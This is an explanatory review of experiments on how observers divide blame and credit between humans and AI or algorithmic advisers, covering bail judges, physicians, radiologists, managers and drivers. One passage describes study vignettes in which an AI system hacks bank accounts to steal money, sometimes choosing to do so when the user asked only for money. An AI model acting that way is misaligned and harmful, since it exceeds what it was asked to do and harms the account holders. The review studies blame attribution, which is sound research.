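A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. Ozer and colleagues estimate that an experiment like theirs would detect an effect the size of the smallest in the first experiment (d = 0.16) only about 60% of the time, and one the size of the largest (d = 0.28) about 96% of the time.

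The published figures also allow a rough calculation of the differences the experiments leave open. A rise of 0.09 with a d of 0.28 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32. With some 400 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is then

1.96 × 0.32 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points either way.

| Comparison | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
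|---|---|---|
| Following the algorithm vs. deciding alone, first experiment | 9 points more blame | 4.5 to 13.5 points more |
| Following vs. overriding the algorithm, first experiment | 3 points more blame for following | 1.5 points less to 7.5 points more |
| Following the algorithm vs. deciding alone, second experiment | 2.6 points more blame | 1.5 points less to 7 points more |

The first experiment rules out any reduction in blame for following the algorithm, at least on average and for this story. The second allows for a very small reduction, but not one large enough to matter much to a judge who worries about the public's reaction.

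The comparison between following and overriding is less settled. There was no significant difference in blame, but this does not establish that people blame both judges equally. They might blame the judge who followed the algorithm noticeably more, or the judge who overrode it very slightly more.

Ozer and colleagues also calculated the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction in the second experiment as 1.1% for following and 0.8% for overriding, which they treat as fairly strong evidence against the predictions. But such calculations assume a true effect, so they provide little evidence that the assumption is right. A simpler and better argument against the idea that following an algorithm shields judges from blame is that the effects ran opposite to the predictions in both experiments.

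Attention checks are another reason for caution. In the Lucid samples, 577 of the 1,500 people in the first experiment failed them, as did 2,233 of the 3,656 in the second. Removing people who haven't read the story is reasonable, but the second sample may no longer match the census after losing 61% of its members. Careful readers may also be unusually willing to think about what a judge owes the public, whereas many people who hear about a real case see only a headline. It is somewhat reassuring that the 1,842 people from the academic survey gave similar results to the first Lucid sample.

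The choice of crime could also matter. A judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver may look lenient whatever the software recommended, and readers have a strong reason to blame somebody when a pedestrian dies. Advice might affect blame more if release looked reasonable at the time and the harm was less severe.

### The outcomes nobody has tested

Ozer and colleagues tested two of the eight combinations of advice, decision and defendant's conduct. In both, the judge releases a defendant who then commits a new offence, after advice to release in one case and advice to detain in the other. They did not test needless detention or any decision that turns out well.

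The experiments don't fully show what incentives judges face, because they hold the decision fixed and vary the advice, while a real judge already has the advice and chooses the decision. A judge with a recommendation to detain must compare the blame for releasing someone who reoffends with the blame for jailing someone who would have been harmless. The experiments measure only the blame for releasing. If judges get almost no blame for jailing a harmless person, they still have a good reason to follow the recommendation, even though overriding it brings no extra blame.

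Ozer and colleagues explain that they could not study needless detention because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. Researchers can still state this in a story, as Lima and colleagues did, or give strong evidence, such as another person's confession to the crime. Readers would then know something the public seldom learns, but their answers would show whether people excuse needless detention or just fail to notice it.

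Surveys suggest that the public would not entirely excuse a judge whose decision ends badly. Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss asked 420 Californians how likely a defendant must be to miss court or commit a new crime before a judge may deny release. The typical answer was 60%, according to *Bail reform*, Palo Alto University's summary of their 2020 study. The typical respondent would also tolerate a risk of up to 33% in someone a judge releases.

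These thresholds imply something about how bad people consider each mistake. If a judge should detain only when

P(misconduct) × harm of misconduct > P(no misconduct) × harm of needless detention,

then a threshold of 60% means that a needless detention is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 times, as bad as misconduct by someone released. A threshold of 33% would make it only half as bad. Either way the respondents gave needless detention considerable weight, at least when they considered the question in the abstract. Individual answers varied widely, and the respondents had no victim to think about. People who accept a 33% risk in a survey may still be furious with the judge when that risk comes true.

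A study that looks only at decisions that end badly can't show whether judges get credit for overrides that end well. If a judge overrides a recommendation to detain and the defendant stays out of trouble, people might admire the judge's independence. Or they might never think about the case, and then overriding could bring a judge blame but hardly ever credit.

### Later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments with judges, or one that crosses following and overriding with good and bad outcomes. The experiment on selfish behaviour shows that such a design can work, because its decision-makers followed or defied advice from a human or an AI and behaved either selfishly or generously.

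*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* found that responsibility depended little on whether the adviser was a human or an AI. When the decision-maker followed the advice, slightly more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI, by 2.0 points for selfish behaviour and 2.6 for generous behaviour, on a scale where the averages were about 35 to 38. When the decision-maker defied the advice, the difference was not significant for either kind of behaviour.

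*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Ozer and colleagues also found increases in blame for judges who had advice, but these were relative to judges acting alone. They found no significant difference in blame between judges with algorithmic advice and judges with human advice. A judge and a probation officer also aren't teammates in the ordinary sense, because only the judge may decide.

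People may react differently to an algorithm's mistake than to a human's, even if they blame the judge equally. *The Unfortunate Tale of the Lavender Panthers* describes an experiment in which 701 online participants read about offenders who were forecast to be low-risk but committed more crime after their release. One group read that an algorithm had made the forecast, and the other that a human had. Those who read about the algorithm had greater odds of considering revenge, or naming and shaming, "extremely right", but lower odds of saying so about protests against unjust laws. The experiment measured support for going around the courts, and it too used a story about wrongful release.

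The main contrary evidence comes from *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026). Liu and Li gave each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating facts. This suggests that the decision was too harsh rather than too lenient, so the study complements the drunk-driving story. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and of the AI from 1 to 7.

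| AI's role | Reviewer's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and organizes documents | Assesses the evidence and makes the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Produces a recommendation with reasons | Can inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | Mainly checks for obvious procedural errors, then confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

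The more the AI did, the less responsible participants held the human. Responsibility fell by 1.12 points from the first version to the second (d of about 1.3). That effect is more than four times the largest in Ozer and colleagues' experiments, and in the opposite direction. The second version is the most relevant to judges, because its reviewer can still reject the recommendation, much as a judge can.

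The two studies made different comparisons, however. Every reviewer in Liu and Li's study used AI, so there is no group in which a human works without it, and no reviewer overrides it. Most importantly, the versions changed the human's job along with the AI's. One reviewer produced a recommendation and another mainly checked somebody else's, so participants could reasonably hold the second less responsible even if the adviser had been a person. Liu and Li warn that their results can't separate the effects of what the AI does, how much authority the human has and how easily the human can intervene.

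Their responsibility score also covers more than blame, since it averages five items, including legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent errors. If participants thought the reviewer in the third version had fewer duties but deserved just as much blame for neglecting them, the score would still fall.

The study's records are also incomplete. Liu and Li can't establish why 18 of 318 candidate records dropped out, or whether those people had already read a story. They have no record of which survey platform they used, how it assigned participants or when they collected the data, and they don't claim to have registered their predictions in advance. These gaps probably don't explain such large differences, but they are a reason to give more weight to Ozer and colleagues' larger, registered experiments.

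Findings still conflict on how people judge someone who seems to have handed a decision over to an algorithm. In Liu and Li's study, participants who thought the decision was less the reviewer's own held the reviewer less responsible. In Ozer and colleagues' second experiment, participants who saw the decision as the algorithm's rather than the judge's tended to blame the judge more.

The path model of blame suggests one way to reconcile them. A reviewer assigned to look for procedural errors has less obligation and less opportunity to reconsider the whole case, and both should reduce blame. A judge has the full power and duty to decide the case regardless of what the software recommends, so relying on it looks like a choice, and a poor one once somebody has died. On this reading, a court could reduce the blame its judges receive by formally giving them less to decide, but a judge who still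 makes the whole decision would not be blamed less for pointing to the score.

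## Are doctors and other professionals judged differently from judges when they follow or override AI?

When a patient is harmed, mock jurors are harder on a doctor who rejected AI advice than on one who accepted it. Ozer and colleagues found no such penalty for judges who overrode an algorithm.

In their drunk-driving story, the algorithm was wrong whenever the judge followed it and right whenever the judge overrode it. This is hard to avoid in a story that ends badly, because when a professional picks the worse of two options, an adviser who agreed was wrong and one who disagreed was right. The medical experiments have the same limitation, but they also vary whether the advice fits normal practice and whether jurors know how often the tool errs. Testing how people react when someone overrides bad advice requires a case that ends well, which an experiment on managers includes.

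### Physicians and the standard of care

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely used an approved AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

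The researchers analyzed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who completed the survey in March 2020. Most of those excluded had failed questions about the story. The exclusions were uneven, leaving 761 people who had read about a physician who accepted the advice and 595 who had read about one who rejected it. Uneven exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less alike, but the results held when the researchers included everyone.

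In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to juries.

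Grouping the four versions by the dose the patient received makes the effect of the advice easier to see.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

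(Tacconelli and colleagues' paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, physicians scored 1.22 points higher when they accepted the AI's advice than when they rejected it, whether they gave the standard dose (5.77 vs. 4.55) or a nonstandard one (5.09 vs. 3.87). They also scored 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Accepting standard advice therefore raised a physician's score by 1.90 points compared with rejecting it (d = 1.14). Accepting nonstandard advice raised it by only 0.54 points (d = 0.31), because the 0.68-point loss for the unusual dose offset part of the 1.22-point gain.

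Most participants seem to have weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. Whenever the two conflicted, ratings formed one cluster; they would have formed two if some participants had cared only about the AI and others only about standard care. Opinion about judges is more divided, since only people with a lot of trust in experts blamed a judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone.

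The effect had shrunk by 2023. Among Americans, accepting the advice added 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and choosing the standard dose added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but rejecting the AI was much less risky for a physician in the second study. The later survey worded its question a little differently and recruited through another company, so the change may have nothing to do with attitudes to AI.

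When the advice was nonstandard, ratings for accepting it and rejecting it did not differ significantly in any of the three later samples. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings equivalent, but their test only rules out differences of half a standard deviation or more.

The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. This may be relevant to judges, whose rulings can be appealed to other judges. If appeal judges resembled these physicians, they would be more lenient than the public but would give the software at least as much weight as the public does. This is speculative, and the physicians came from only four academic hospitals.

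Unlike the research on judges, these experiments compare how people view accepting and rejecting the same advice when the decision turns out badly. A physician who receives standard advice is clearly safer accepting it. But every physician in these scenarios had an AI system, so the results cannot show whether doctors are better off with advice than without it.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI saw

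In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist being sued by a patient or the patient's family over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and lung cancer for 682. Participants answered a single question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff.

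AuntMinnie's radiology news report *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version of a case against a radiologist who missed an abnormality. In the control version, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, an AI program either caught the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the program was wrong.

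| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Surden predicted that judges would face this exposure.

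Agreeing with a mistaken AI made no significant difference to how the radiologist was judged, but the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Each group had roughly 130 people, and the average effect across the two stories was 4 points in the radiologist's favour, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Ozer and colleagues' results leave much less room for a protective effect for judges.

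The AI did help the defendant when participants learned that its all-clears were almost always right. In the brain bleed case, 34% then sided with the plaintiff, 22 percentage points fewer than when there was no AI. In the lung cancer case, the difference was 9 points, which could be due to chance.

Telling participants about false alarms also helped the radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. It removed the whole penalty in the brain-bleed story, but in the cancer story the share siding with the plaintiff fell by less than 6 percentage points. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the perceived severity of the two conditions may explain the difference.

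In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it errs. That fits the result for false alarms better than the result for all-clears, because a 1% error rate for all-clears makes the program look very reliable. A simpler explanation for both results is that each error rate made the radiologist's reading look more reasonable. A bleed missed by a program that is wrong about only one all-clear in a hundred was probably hard to see, and ignoring an alarm is easier to defend when half of the program's alarms are false.

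Courts could try something similar by publishing how often defendants whom a tool rates low-risk reoffend or miss court. Judges probably shouldn't expect the same benefit, because a tool with an AUC of around 0.7 is unlikely to be wrong about only 1% of the people it rates low-risk unless misconduct is very rare. The *Loomis* warnings describe a score's weaknesses, but they give no error rate, and they are in a report for the judge rather than the public.

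How the radiologist worked also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up by the same team with 282 participants. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist disagreed after reading the scan either once or twice. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after one reading and 53% after two. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were apparently giving credit for the effort. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

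### Managers and officials

In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, one participant received an AI recommendation and decided whether to follow it. Another participant, acting as a manager, then set that person's bonus. Managers paid less to people who had departed from the recommendation, even when doing so had led to a better result (Workplace Journal, *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct*, 2025).

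If the public treated judges this way, a judge who released a man against advice to detain him would get little credit even if the man stayed out of trouble. But a manager may reasonably want staff to follow a system the firm has chosen, whereas a judge is supposed to be independent. The researchers' press release, distributed by ResponseSource, doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the pay cut, so the penalty could be trivial.

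The public may judge officials differently from judges. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) ran a vignette experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens about errors in public administration. Participants assigned less blame when an AI had made the error, or when a decision made with AI help had gone wrong. Ozer and colleagues found the opposite for AI-assisted decisions by American judges, who were blamed slightly more. One possible reason is that people expect officials to apply rules and judges to exercise judgment. But the studies also differ in country, type of harm and wording, any of which could explain the difference.

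### Why judges might be treated differently

The gap between physicians and judges remains when similar study designs are compared. When the physician's dose was fixed and only the AI's advice varied, as in the drunk-driving story, rejecting the advice lowered ratings by about 20% of the scale's range in 2020 and 7% in 2023. In Ozer and colleagues' first experiment, any penalty for overriding was at most about 1.5%, given the margin of error.

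Part of this gap may exist because the studies asked different questions. The medical studies asked whether a decision was reasonable or met a duty, while Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame the judge deserved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that moral blame differs from financial responsibility. Someone could accept that a reasonable judge might have granted probation and still blame the judge for the pedestrian's death. A study that asked both questions about the same judge could show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

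The best-supported explanation is that people expect judges to decide personally, but the evidence for it comes only from research on judges. Ozer and colleagues' second experiment suggests that judges who follow advice get extra blame for handing over the decision. If so, overriding the advice would look no worse than following it. Neither Tobia and colleagues nor Bernstein and colleagues report asking whether the doctor had handed over the decision, so it isn't clear that people hold doctors to a different standard. The benefit of a second reading suggests that people value independent work from radiologists too.

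The standard of care clearly affects how people rate physicians, and judges have no close equivalent, except perhaps sentencing guidelines. But the standard does not create the penalty for rejecting AI advice. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, that penalty was the same whether or not the physician gave standard treatment.

Another difference is that a brain bleed is already on the scan, where another expert can check for it, while a bail judge has to predict what someone will do. People may find it easier to condemn a professional who missed something that was there than one who made a poor prediction. This could help explain the results for radiologists, but Oncology-AI also made a prediction, about which dose would work, and participants still penalized physicians for rejecting it.

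In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods for evaluating judges' overrides even though no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If the public tolerates overrides by judges more than overrides by doctors, the judges' track record does not explain the difference.

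The effect of legal liability is still speculative. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. It also cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, some commentators expect that ignoring AI could become negligent once its use is part of standard care.

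Judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, though a bad decision may bring criticism, a reversal on appeal or, in some American states, a lost election. Mock jurors may side with a patient partly because they want somebody to pay for the harm. That motive would not apply when people evaluate a judge, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

Judges' immunity changes how much a given reaction matters. If the share of jurors who side with the plaintiff rises from 56% to 73%, a radiologist may lose a case or have to settle it for more. In Ozer and colleagues' first experiment, the extra blame had no detectable effect on whether people would vote for the judge.

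## How do observers divide blame and credit between the judge and the machine?

Observers often blame both the human and the machine for the same bad outcome, and blaming the machine reduces the human's share only partly, if at all. Ozer and colleagues found that blaming the algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge. In several other studies, people held a human somewhat less responsible when an AI was involved, but the size of the reduction depends on what the human did and how the researchers asked about responsibility.

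Suppose a judge follows software's advice to release a man, who then commits a robbery. Suppose also that the public would assign 60 points of blame to a judge who released him without advice. If blame is a fixed sum and the software gets 20 points, the judge gets 40. If people assess each party separately, the judge still gets 60 and the software gets another 20. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each party's responsibility weakens when several take part in a decision, covers the cases in between, such as 50 points for the judge and 20 for the software.

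### Humans and AI in the same bail cases

In Lima and colleagues' bail experiments, 200 participants rated human and AI advisers, and 194 others rated human and AI decision-makers. The table shows how much more responsibility they gave the human than the AI, in points on the scale from −3 to 3.

| Meaning of responsibility | Human adviser minus AI adviser | Human decision-maker minus AI decision-maker |
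|---|---|---|
| Authority (is in charge) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power (has the skills) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task (has the job) | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation (should make sure it happens) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Answerability (should give reasons) | 0.17 | −0.02* |
| Cause | 0.12* | 0.09* |
| Blame | 0.11* | 0.03* |
| Liability | 0.12* | −0.05* |
| Praise | 0.13* | 0.46 |

(* Not statistically significant. Lima and colleagues count blame and praise as one of their eight meanings.)

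Participants thought the AI had less authority and less skill than a human, yet they blamed it about as much. They rated answerability highest of all, expecting an explanation from the AI as much as from the human judge. A tool with a secret formula, like the one in *Loomis*, would not meet that expectation.

The equal blame for the AI and the human is a little puzzling. Lima and colleagues attribute it to participants seeing both as causes, but the path model of blame also includes obligation and capacity. Participants thought the AI had less obligation and less skill, so the model seems to predict that they would blame it less.

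Participants may have seemed to blame humans and machines alike because they were reluctant to blame anyone. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all the meanings, below cause and praise, which averaged close to neutral. The experiments could detect differences of about 0.2 points in obligation, but participants rated blame for only some of the stories, so a difference of that size in blame could have gone undetected.

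The average may also hide a disagreement. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blame AI as much as they blame other actors if they think it is a suitable target for blame, and otherwise don't blame it. If both groups are large, few people hold the moderate view that the average implies.

The main limitation here is that neither experiment measured how people split blame for one decision between a judge and a machine. In the first, participants blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one, but they never rated the judge who took the advice. The second had no adviser.

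The judge also followed the advice in every story, because the Florida data did not record what the judges had decided. Lima and colleagues suggest that if a judge rejected the advice, some of the adviser's responsibility might shift to the judge. That is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data.

### Does blaming the machine spare the human?

Some studies can't answer this question because their participants have to divide a fixed total of blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 mock jurors read about harm involving generative AI. They split the fault, in percentages adding up to 100, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They could therefore blame the AI more only by blaming someone else less, a constraint that people reading about a judge in a newspaper don't have.

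Studies that use a separate scale for each party are more useful. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 online participants about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver's AI assistant is either switched off or gives a warning, by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. Some participants read that the cars crashed and others that they didn't. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant each were, from −100 to 100.

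After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible (d = 0.54) and the assistant 47 points more responsible (d = 0.95) if the assistant had been on. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants called the assistant a tool even while they held it responsible.

One way to compare such results is to divide what the human loses by what the machine gains:

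offset = (fall in the human's rating) / (rise in the machine's rating).

An offset of 1 means that total blame is fixed, so any blame the machine receives reduces the human's share by the same amount. An offset of 0 means that the human's blame doesn't fall, and a negative offset means that people blame the human more. The offset for the crash is 28/47, or about 0.6.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also measured blame for the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. Their participants read about an AI system that steals money for a user by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74.

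In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Participants gave each part almost as much blame as they had given the whole. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI raised total blame from 134 points to 191, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount. The split reduced blame for the user from 50 points to 28 when the user had only asked for money, but did not reduce it when the user had ordered the hacking.

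The next table compares these results with two described earlier, from Liu and Li's story about a legal reviewer who used AI and Ozer and colleagues' story about the judge and the drunk driver.

| Study | What changed | Human's rating | Machine's rating | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues, crash | Assistant on instead of off | −28 | +47 | 0.6 |
| Longin and colleagues, no crash | Assistant on instead of off | −43 | +137 | 0.3 |
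| Liu and Li | AI does most of the analysis instead of searching documents | −1.7 | +2.8 | 0.6 |
| Carro and Lagnado | AI chooses the crime instead of the user | −37 | +26 | 1.4 |
| Ozer and colleagues, first experiment | Judge follows an algorithm instead of deciding alone | +9 | Above zero | Negative |

The offsets vary too widely for any single rule about sharing to explain. Differences in the human's conduct explain much of the variation. In Carro and Lagnado's study the user was no longer a criminal, and in Liu and Li's the reviewer had less to do, so participants had reason to blame the human less whatever they thought of the AI. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the judge made the same decision with the same powers in every version, and participants did not blame the judge any less.

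The driving study is harder to fit into this explanation, because the driver's job was the same whether or not the assistant was on. But the comparison may exaggerate how much the AI reduced the driver's responsibility, since every driver had an assistant and some participants may have faulted the driver for crossing a junction in poor visibility with it off. A follow-up with 194 participants replaced the AI with a mechanical warning device. Longin and colleagues conclude that participants did not share responsibility with the device, whose own responsibility rating did not rise when it was on. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points (confidence interval 6 to 29), although the fall was not significant in their main statistical model. Any working warning device may therefore reduce the driver's responsibility, and AI may add less to that effect than the main result implies.

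Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. Participants gave the person 87 points of blame and the AI 57. The person got as much blame for obeying the AI as for giving it the same order, while an AI that obeyed a person got only 47. The person who obeys the AI is only a rough parallel to a judge who follows advice, because hacking a bank is plainly a crime and releasing a defendant whom a tested tool rates low-risk is not.

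*The Power of Advice* (Hanson, Starr and colleagues, 2024) also found little sign that advisers and deciders split a fixed amount of blame. Its experiments, with 555 and 1,326 participants, used moral dilemmas involving human and robot advisers. Participants blamed advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. They also penalized deciders who ignored moral advice, especially a robot that ignored a human's advice.

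That penalty seems to conflict with the finding that people blamed judges no more for overriding an algorithm than for following it. But the largest penalty was for a machine that disregarded a person, and a judge who overrides a risk score is a person disregarding a machine. Ignoring advice that an act is wrong may also look like indifference to right and wrong, whereas ignoring a risk score may look like a different reading of the evidence.

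### Does an AI adviser give more cover than a human one?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether AI reduces or increases the responsibility of the human who works with it. The first is *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had provided input, by about as much as if a human adviser had, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the reduction could be small.

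The second study, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. In each experiment, a two-member team at a bank processed loans, and an internal investigation found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details. The human's partner was either an AI system or another employee. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, where 0 meant the partner was fully responsible and 100 meant the human was.

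| Who judged | Mistake | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | Falsified financial details | About 65 | 51 |
| Observers | Filing error | 65 | 54 |
| Observers | Discrimination | 64 | 55 |
| Participants imagining themselves in the team | Discrimination (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Participants imagining themselves in the team | Loans beyond clients' means | 59 | 48 |
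| Participants imagining themselves in the team | Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |

The increase was between 7 and 14 points, and it appeared whether the harm was serious or minor.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The MIT researchers compared people who had AI input with people who had none. The bank experiments compared an AI partner with a human partner and never included someone working alone. An employee who made the same mistake alone would presumably bear all the responsibility, so a share of 65 could still be a reduction. Both studies are compatible with the idea that any partner lowers a person's responsibility, but an AI lowers it less than a human does. They disagree only about whether an AI lowers it as much.

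On that narrower question, the question format may account for much of the effect in the bank experiments. Suppose observers think the employee deserves 60 points out of 100 whoever the partner is. They would also give a human partner 60 points, but an AI only 32. (These numbers are invented.) On a shared slider, the employee's share is

60 / (60 + 60) = 50% with a human partner, and

60 / (60 + 32) ≈ 65% with an AI.

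The human's share rises by 15 points although nobody thinks any worse of the human. A real increase in blame could produce the same slider result. The difference matters to a judge because voters and newspaper editors react to how bad the judge looks, much more than to how blame is split between the judge and the software.

The experiments also didn't tell participants which team member had made the mistake, so they had to rely on general ideas about people and machines. But in the stories about judges, readers know who recommended what and who signed the order. Each party's role is also clear in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, where it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

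Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. Carro and Lagnado described exactly who did what, and participants still blamed a person 40 points more than an AI for carrying out an order to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom to refuse.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* offers a similar explanation. In its second experiment, participants assigned the human a share of responsibility 12.2 points higher when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. They also saw the human as having more autonomy relative to the AI partner, which accounted for about 5.3 of those points. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their view of the AI to fit their earlier answer.

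If autonomy is the reason, the kind of task should matter. Two bank employees are equals, and replacing one with an AI makes the partnership unequal. A judge and a probation officer are already unequal, so replacing the officer with software changes less. This may be why Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two advisers.

The type of wrong may explain why the MIT researchers found a reduction and Ozer and colleagues didn't. When a decision looks racially biased, observers wonder about the decision-maker's motives. If an algorithm was involved, the bias may have come from the software instead. Nobody suspects that the judge in the drunk-driving story wanted a pedestrian to die, so the advice had no bad motive to explain away. Using an algorithm might therefore give a judge some protection against charges of prejudice, but not against charges of poor judgment. No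 experiment has compared the two charges against the same judge.

### Credit

People are less willing to praise an AI that makes decisions than a human who does. In Lima and colleagues' second experiment, participants gave human judges 0.46 points more praise than the AI for the same bail decisions, but blamed the two nearly equally. In the first experiment, they praised human and AI advisers about equally. Lima and colleagues suggest that people reserve praise for whoever controls the outcome, and that praising software may seem pointless because praise is partly a way to encourage someone.

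The second reason seems like it should apply to blame too, since software can't feel ashamed. Lima and colleagues reply that people have a strong urge to blame somebody when harm occurs. That may be true, but a strong urge would not produce the low blame ratings their participants gave overall.

Longin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Participants held an active AI assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the cars crashed (d = 1.64). They held the driver about equally responsible in both cases. After a crash, they rated the assistant 68 points less responsible than the driver, but when there was no crash, they rated the two about equally.

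The findings are compatible because Lima and colleagues compared a machine with a human, while Longin and colleagues compared good outcomes with bad ones. An AI can get more credit than blame and still get less credit than a person would for the same decision. The AI's role also differed between the studies. The driving assistant resembles an adviser, and Lima and colleagues found no significant gap in praise between AI and human advisers either.

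However, the driving result has a simpler explanation than generosity towards AI. The assistant warned the driver in both stories, but the warning prevented the crash in only one. An assistant that gives a sound warning deserves some credit if the driver avoids the crash and little blame if the driver doesn't. The equivalent in court would be a judge who receives a correct recommendation to detain and either follows or overrides it. The experiment does not show how much credit or blame people give a machine whose advice is wrong.

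With that caution, the results for the driver are discouraging for judges who hope to share responsibility. The active assistant reduced the driver's responsibility by 43 points when things went well and by 28 when they went badly. If the same happened in court, a judge who followed an algorithm would lose more credit than blame. In practice, judges seldom have much credit to lose, since the public rarely hears about releases that go well.

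People may also approve less of an AI adviser than a human one before any outcome is known. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) gave participants a parole case and an insanity plea, each with an argument from a human or an AI legal adviser. The AI's arguments changed people's minds as much as the human's did, but participants approved less of the AI for giving them. The gaps in approval were 8 to 10 points out of 100 in the first study (196 participants), where the smaller gap was not significant, and 12 to 23 points in the second (211 participants), where participants saw both advisers. They trusted the AI's competence slightly less than the human's, and its morals much less.

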